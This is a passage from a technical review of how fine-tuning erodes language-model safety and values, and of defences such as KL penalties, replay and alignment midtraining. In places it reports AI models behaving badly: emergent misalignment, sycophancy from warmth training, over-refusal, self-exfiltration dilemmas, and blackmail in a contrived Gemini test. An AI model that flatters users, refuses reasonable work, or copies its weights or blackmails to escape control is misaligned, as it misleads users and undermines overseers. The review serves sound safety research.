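Kaczér and colleagues also checked whether the defences prevent a model from learning something legitimate. They made up an algebra task in which the symbols +, −, × and ÷ have either their usual meanings or new ones. They used questions about Faroese texts as a more realistic test, because Faroese has only 70,000 speakers and models know little of it. Finally, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school maths with reinforcement learning:

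| Task | Before | Plain training | KL | LDIFS | Persona vector | Inoculation | Interleaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, usual symbols | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% | 36.0% | 36.8% | 35.9% | 37.1% |
| Algebra, + and × swapped | 0.0% | 30.0% | 0.0% | 29.4% | 34.9% | 34.6% | 36.1% |
| Algebra, all four symbols changed | 0.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 37.7% | 39.2% | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| Faroese | 0.0% | 41.6% | 44.6% | 39.5% | 48.8% | 43.0% | 40.3% |
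| Maths, reinforcement learning | 66.3% | 90.7% | 87.7% | – | 38.3% | 91.0% | 91.3% |

(The interleaving column uses selected examples, except in the last row, where the examples are random.)

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the new meanings, which is a stronger effect than theory suggests. At λ = 0.1, the formula for the best compromise at a single token still allows a probability of about 91% for an answer to which the old model gave almost no probability. The software may scale the penalty differently from that formula, or the run may have been too short to overcome the penalty. Either way, a firm can't assume that a small λ will have a small effect.

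The Faroese result suggests that new knowledge isn't the problem. A likely explanation is that the old model's predictions were low-confidence for Faroese but confidently wrong for the altered symbols. Contract language includes both cases. A firm's filing codes may be new to the model, but if the firm defines "day" to exclude weekends, the training has to replace a meaning the model has already learned.

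Persona vectors improved the Faroese score, and the gain held up over five repeated runs, though nobody has established why. They failed badly in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from answers it writes during training, and steering it toward evil probably spoils those answers. A stronger KL penalty also hurt in reinforcement learning, lowering the maths score to 78.3% at λ = 0.3 and 61.3% at λ = 1.

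### Why matching hidden states worked once and failed once

Learning without Forgetting and LDIFS both penalise changes to hidden states on the new task's text. Learning without Forgetting cut harmful responses on maths from 66.0% to 2.7%, but LDIFS left emergent misalignment unchanged.

The LDIFS penalty was probably too weak to have any effect. Kaczér and colleagues tried five penalty weights from 0.01 to 1.0, and broad misalignment on the legal data stayed between 25.3% and 26.9%. The model also learned the bad advice equally well at every setting. A penalty strong enough to hold the hidden states in place should slow learning, as Learning without Forgetting did on maths. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how a much stronger LDIFS penalty would perform.

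The two methods also constrain different layers. In the version that Alssum and colleagues tested, Learning without Forgetting matches only the last hidden state, which the model converts directly into token probabilities. This makes it very similar to the KL penalty, which did work against emergent misalignment. LDIFS applies its penalty to every fifth layer. Lee and colleagues showed that a model can lose its refusals even when its early layers are frozen, so constraining those layers may add little.

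The training data also differed. Learning without Forgetting succeeded only in runs where at most a tenth of the data was harmful, and it failed when a fifth was. The LDIFS runs used entirely harmful data. Separating these explanations would require running both methods on the same data and raising each penalty until both reduced learning by the same amount.

### Could better training settings do as much?

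All of these comparisons use plain fine-tuning as the baseline, and a badly configured baseline makes every defence look good. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that much of the damage comes from poor choices of learning rate, batch size and similar settings. They fully fine-tuned chat models on Dolly, the harmless instruction dataset, and measured harmful responses on one standard set of requests:

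| Method | Safety data? | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Phi-3 3B | Llama 2's score on tricky harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, usual settings | No | 16.0% | 63.5% | 49.0% | 80.5% |
| Plain, best settings | No | 4.6% | 13.3% | 18.3% | 74.8% |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.6% | 2.5% | 4.6% | 67.6% |
| Weight averaging | No | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.5% | 80.0% |

For Llama 2, better settings did about as much as replaying public safety examples, which gave 4.8%. The model's chat score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. But its score on tricky harmless requests fell by almost six points, so part of the safety improvement may be over-refusal. A uniform penalty on weight changes barely helped, at 14.4%.

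The fourth method keeps a running average of the weights during training:

θ_avg ← η · θ_avg + (1 − η) · θ

Kim and colleagues say that this retains the original model's knowledge of safety, but the printed formula can't do that at the values they used. With η = 0.25, the original weights make up less than a millionth of the average after ten steps, so the average is nearly identical to the newly trained model. The experiments probably used a different update. The team also tried merging the original weights back into the trained model. An equal mix of the two brought harmful responses below 3%, which agrees with Farn and colleagues' results.

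This objection partly applies to the refusal study. Alssum and colleagues used the same learning rate (0.00005), batch size (five) and number of passes through the data (three) for every task and model. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, that learning rate and small batches were among the most damaging choices. LoRA normally tolerates higher learning rates than full fine-tuning, so the settings aren't directly comparable, but the 66.0% for plain fine-tuning on maths might well fall if the settings were tuned. That would narrow the gap between plain fine-tuning and the other methods, but it wouldn't obviously change the ranking of the defences, because they all used the same settings.

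### The same questions on newer models

Both comparisons rely on older models with at most 32 billion parameters. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, built a common test bench and ran it on somewhat newer ones. They trained each model with LoRA for one pass over harmless data and measured the average share of harmful requests it refused across seven benchmarks. The table gives the change in percentage points:

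| Model | Refusals before | Maths | Code | Everyday instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fine-tuning on maths problems is the most common test in this literature, but in this comparison it did the least damage to three of the four models, and legal data did far more. A method that looks sufficient after maths training may therefore have had little damage to prevent. The choice of benchmark matters just as much as the training data. After medical training, the same Llama model refused 79.5% of the requests in one set and 22.1% in another.

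On this test bench, seven defences, including Lisa, AsFT and SPPFT, barely improved on plain fine-tuning and failed to transfer between model families. Lisa did much better in Alssum and colleagues' tests, possibly because they could give it examples from the same data that had taught their model to refuse. Seth and colleagues used commercial releases, for which no outsider has that data. Each of their results also comes from a single run with their own version of the method, so an unsuitable setting could explain the poor performance.

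The methods that scored highest often made the model refuse more harmful requests than it originally had. Llama 3.1 refused 80.3% of harmful requests originally and 51.9% after legal training. SafeGrad, which alters gradients that conflict with safety, raised the rate to 93.6%. Task Arithmetic, which adds back a change in weights learned from safety training, raised it to 72.8%. Negative Preference Optimization, which trains the finished model away from harmful answers, raised it to 82.8%. Seth and colleagues highlight SafeGrad's result, but Negative Preference Optimization came closest to the original rate, so it better suits a firm that wants to restore its old model's behavior and can supply the harmful answers that the method trains against.

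## Do findings about refusals carry over to a model's wider values?

Most of the scores in those comparisons count refusals or correct answers. A firm may also care which positions its model takes on controversial issues, whether it admits ignorance, and how it behaves under pressure to be dishonest. Researchers can't read these values directly from the weights, so they infer them from behaviour. To measure stances, they ask contested questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and classify the answers. To measure a trait like honesty, they ask about things that don't exist and check whether the model admits ignorance. Tests of behaviour under pressure are more elaborate and might involve a user who insists on a false belief, or a dilemma in which the wrong choice brings some advantage.

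A test of whether fine-tuning changed a model's values needs many samples per question, both before and after, because a small change in a single answer may be noise. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measures how stable a model's ratings are when it answers the same question repeatedly in the same persona. Harmless fine-tuning lowered this stability by 60% on average. When the ratings varied, they differed by only one point on the scale in about 70% of cases.

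### Refusals can survive while honesty slips

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) gives the clearest example of a shift that a refusal test would miss. The researchers took real conversations, rewrote the model's answers to sound warmer while keeping the same content, and fine-tuned five chat models on the results. A company might train a customer service model in much the same way.

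The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their scores on general knowledge and school maths were also similar, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. But their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions and by 8.4 on TruthfulQA. The average increase over four tests was 7.4 points, or 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. The warm models were also more likely to agree with users who stated a false belief.

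As a control, the team fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations but with cold, direct answers. Their error rates changed by −13 to +3 points, so the warm style probably caused most of the damage. The earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that the open-weight models were fine-tuned with LoRA on 1,617 conversations, so using an adapter didn't prevent the damage.

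The refusal test missed the change because warmth has much more to do with whether to contradict an unhappy user than with whether to explain how to make a bomb. Other alignment tests are also poor substitutes for one another. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on many such tests across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average rank correlation between tests was only 0.11, although a single common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, more than chance would produce. These figures compare different models, and changes within one model during fine-tuning might be more closely related.

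### Ordinary instruction data can set a model's stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models' stances through post-training. They selected 550 questions on 11 contested topics, adapted from prompts that people in 75 countries had written. At each checkpoint, the procedure was:

1. Sample five answers to every question.
2. Have GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer supports, opposes or is neutral on the topic.
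3. Average these probabilities over the answers and questions for each topic.

Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

Researchers trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, or on Alpaca's everyday instructions. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, and the model reached that level after about 9% of the training steps. Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by one point and that of a supportive answer by 15. These shifts match the datasets' content. Among the examples most relevant to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. People choose both datasets to teach general instruction following, not for their politics.

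Preference training, which came next, changed the model's stances less. On abortion, immigration and climate change, three common methods lowered the probability of a neutral answer by 5 to 24 points. Bhatia and colleagues call these drifts minimal, though the largest exceeds the 15-point rise in support from training on Alpaca. They found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually take similar stances, so training on them provides little signal to change the model's own.

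On a dataset built so that the two answers took opposite sides, DPO moved the model 53 points toward support on immigration. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method with a KL penalty, moved it by at most two points in either direction. Weakening the penalty allowed larger drifts, so the penalty probably held the stances in place. That is encouraging, but the training prompts covered the same topics as the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty applied while training on contract questions would preserve a stance on immigration.

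Google DeepMind's interpretability team found something similar in much larger models. It applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and the resulting models scored much like the production versions on tests of safety, alignment and reward hacking. The team doesn't claim that this holds for other model families.

A firm that runs SFT is therefore using the training stage that seems to influence values most, and a routine run could change values that nobody meant to change. The risk may be smaller than in these results, because Bhatia and colleagues started from base models, which had no assistant training to overwrite, and business data such as contracts contains few opinions on topics like immigration. But the warmth experiment started from finished chat models, and a change of style was enough to make them less honest. A firm that trains on support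 letters that nearly always agree with the customer should check whether its model has learned to agree too much.

### A repair tested on honesty

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a rare test of a weight-based repair on a trait other than refusing harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer factual questions, after which it more often invented answers to unanswerable questions. A simple classifier trained on the original model's hidden states could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions in the fine-tuned model. The model's honesty also recovered substantially after 60 updates on suitable examples. Refusals show the same pattern, which *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) confirms for harmless training data.

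To repair honesty, Shi and colleagues look for neurons that matter for honesty but not for the new task. If s_hon and s_task are a neuron's average squared gradients on the two kinds of example, its priority is

s_hon · log(s_hon / s_task)

The repair restores the original weights of high-priority neurons in the layers where fine-tuning changed them most, then adjusts those neurons to work with the rest of the fine-tuned network. It requires the aligned checkpoint and a small set of honesty examples.

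The table gives results on two of the five honesty tests. F1 combines how many unanswerable questions the model catches with how often it is right to call a question unanswerable. The gap is the rate at which the model declines unanswerable questions, minus the rate at which it declines answerable ones:

| Model | Made-up concepts: F1 | Gap | False premises: F1 | Gap | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
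| Fine-tuned | 35.5% | 13.8 | 56.5% | 23.3 | 30.7% |
| Rehearsal | 67.0% | 1.4 | 67.1% | 2.3 | 29.2% |
| Neuron repair | 71.9% | 35.8 | 68.3% | 17.6 | 30.3% |

Rehearsal looks successful by F1, but the model declined answerable questions almost as often as unanswerable ones, which is the honesty equivalent of over-refusal. When half the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines all of them gets an F1 of 66.7%, almost the same as rehearsal's score. The neuron repair did better on made-up concepts, though it narrowed the gap on false premises. Shi and colleagues estimate that it recovers about a third of the lost honesty.

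The idea behind a refusal repair can work at least partly for another trait, honesty, but the researchers had to target that trait with honesty examples. There is no reason to expect that restoring the neurons behind refusals would also restore honesty.

### Training values in from the start

If developers could instil values more firmly, customers would need to do less to preserve them during fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* tests this with four models of 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had about 1% of synthetic documents added, which described well-behaved AI systems for one model and badly behaved ones for the other.

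The test consists of 4,174 dilemmas with two options, such as whether an AI should report a security flaw or use it to copy its own weights. On questions related to the synthetic documents, the ordinary base model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Training on documents about badly behaved AI raised this to 51%, and training on documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. On questions from a textbook that the documents didn't cover, the documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate from 40% to 6%. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI.

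The team then trained the finished models on 1.86 million harmless conversations of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The benefit survived, but the run can't show that pretraining protects values from erosion, because misalignment rates stayed roughly level in every version, including the ordinary one.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) show in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that values and refusals can respond to different stages of training. They added short first-person reflections, based on a written constitution, to about 10% of the pretraining documents. Some models with 3 billion weights were trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, while another was trained on them only in midtraining, the final stage of pretraining. All received the same SFT.

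Early reflections led the models to rank truthfulness and justice first in dilemmas, whereas the other models ranked learning and creativity first. Reflections in midtraining alone did not change these priorities, but they made the model at least as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) as early reflections did. A developer who tested only jailbreaks would have concluded that reflections in midtraining were enough.

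OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is less encouraging about the late stage. The company trained a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the *Alignment Pretraining* documents, then applied its reasoning training. Good and bad documents still produced different answers to the original dilemmas, but the difference was smaller. Results were similar on most chat tests, and the agentic tests, in which a model carries out tasks, showed no significant difference on average. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect, so a full production model might behave differently.

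### Reinforcement learning on good conduct

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI trained values in later, during reinforcement learning. They wrote realistic conversations that called for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and rewarded answers that showed those traits. These conversations made up 5% of the run. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other alignment tests, by 9.1 points on average. Rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations produced no significant gain on a representative set of ten tests, so the reward mattered more than the topics.

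In one of two tests of persistence, the team prompted the models to act as a bad medical adviser. The ordinary model's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A helpful medical prompt improved both models about equally, so the training hadn't made the model ignore prompts in general.

Second, the team fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The table shows how far their scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1:

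| Test | Without the RL | With beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Clinicians' conversations (HealthBench Professional) | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Broad misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and conduct | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned the bad medical advice, but it spread much less in the one with beneficial-trait training. That would help a firm whose fine-tuning data contains a few bad examples. However, the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. Beneficial-trait training also made the model more cautious, raising refusals in everyday conversations from 1.5% to 2.7%. The researchers report no test of whether the beneficial traits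 persist after harmless fine-tuning, which is the kind most firms do.

### A few examples can decide between two motives

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that values from midtraining can be very easy to override. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained one model on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers that follow a charter of fair allocation, and another on documents about dispatchers that maximise profit. After general instruction training, both models learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew.

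When the two motives conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose profit 92% of the time. The team then replaced 164 of the first model's training examples, or 2%, with cases where the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The first model's rate of following the charter fell to 13%. Making the reverse change to the second model's examples cut its rate of choosing profit to 46%.

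The values may be less fragile than the 2% figure makes them look. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so only the 2% showed which one to follow, and they all favoured the same one. But real files can have this structure too. Most of a bank's advice letters may recommend products that suit the customer and also earn the bank a fee, and a handful that put the fee first could determine which motive the model learns.

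Asking the altered model about its values wouldn't have revealed the change, because in ordinary chat it described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A firm that wants to know whether its model still puts customers first should also test it on cases where doing so costs money.

Midtraining also only partly filled the gaps in later training. When fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. In another model with its reasoning switched off, midtraining raised charter-following by 34 points when supervised fine-tuning taught the task, but by only 8 points when reinforcement learning did. Most of these results come from one fictional setting with one run per condition.

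Some of the studies that Baines and colleagues review found that midtraining improves a model's behavior in unfamiliar situations and that the improvement lasts through reinforcement learning. Others found that it fades, or weakens when the model has to resist active pressure. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can learn different values from identical fine-tuning if they were trained on different documents beforehand. A firm's dataset may therefore have different side effects on two checkpoints that seem equally well behaved.

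### What transfers from refusals to values

These experiments vary how a developer instils values and then give every version the same further training. Most tests of freezing, EWC, KL penalties and replay instead start from one checkpoint, vary the fine-tuning method, and measure refusals or skills. Because the designs differ, a firm can't simply combine their results. Values that persist through training on Python exercises may not persist through training on a year of sales letters, and a method that preserves refusals may not preserve honesty.

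A lower learning rate or a merge with the old weights limits every kind of change, so it should usually reduce drift in values too. Farn and colleagues' experiments support this, since merging restored instruction following as well as refusals. A KL penalty should also help preserve any values that its prompts elicit.

There is much less reason to expect methods aimed at refusals to preserve a model's wider values. Freezing layers chosen with harmful prompts, or holding the scores of "I" and "cannot" steady, may limit other changes only by accident. Replaying refusals can move a model away from its old values by teaching it to turn down reasonable requests.

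The size of an effect on refusals carries over least well to wider values. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the refusal rate on some request from 99% to 95%. If the only two answers are "refuse" and "comply", the KL divergence from old to new is about 0.025 nats. For a model that originally took each side of an argument half the time, the same divergence would allow one side's share to rise from 50% to 61%. A penalty that leaves firmly trained behaviour looking almost intact can therefore allow a clear shift in behaviour that was less consistent to begin with, which includes many of the model's stances.

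### Keeping values that were wrong to begin with

All these methods treat the aligned checkpoint as the standard, but the checkpoint may have faults. Google DeepMind's interpretability team identified three traits that Gemini has after SFT alone and that other models lack: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Removing training examples that show unwanted traits often worked surprisingly poorly. If the developer struggles to remove a trait even with access to all the data, a customer who fine-tunes with a strong KL penalty will probably preserve it in the model.

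Replay and distillation also preserve subtler faults. If a model learned from Alpaca to support whatever a question proposes, the replay data it generates will pass that habit on, and distillation will restore the habit if fine-tuning weakens it. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that techniques for making good traits persist could also lock in undesirable ones.

A firm should therefore test the checkpoint's values before deciding to preserve them. It can use the old answers it likes for replay or as a KL target. It has to write better answers to replace the rest, and judge the new model by those replacements instead of by its distance from the old model.
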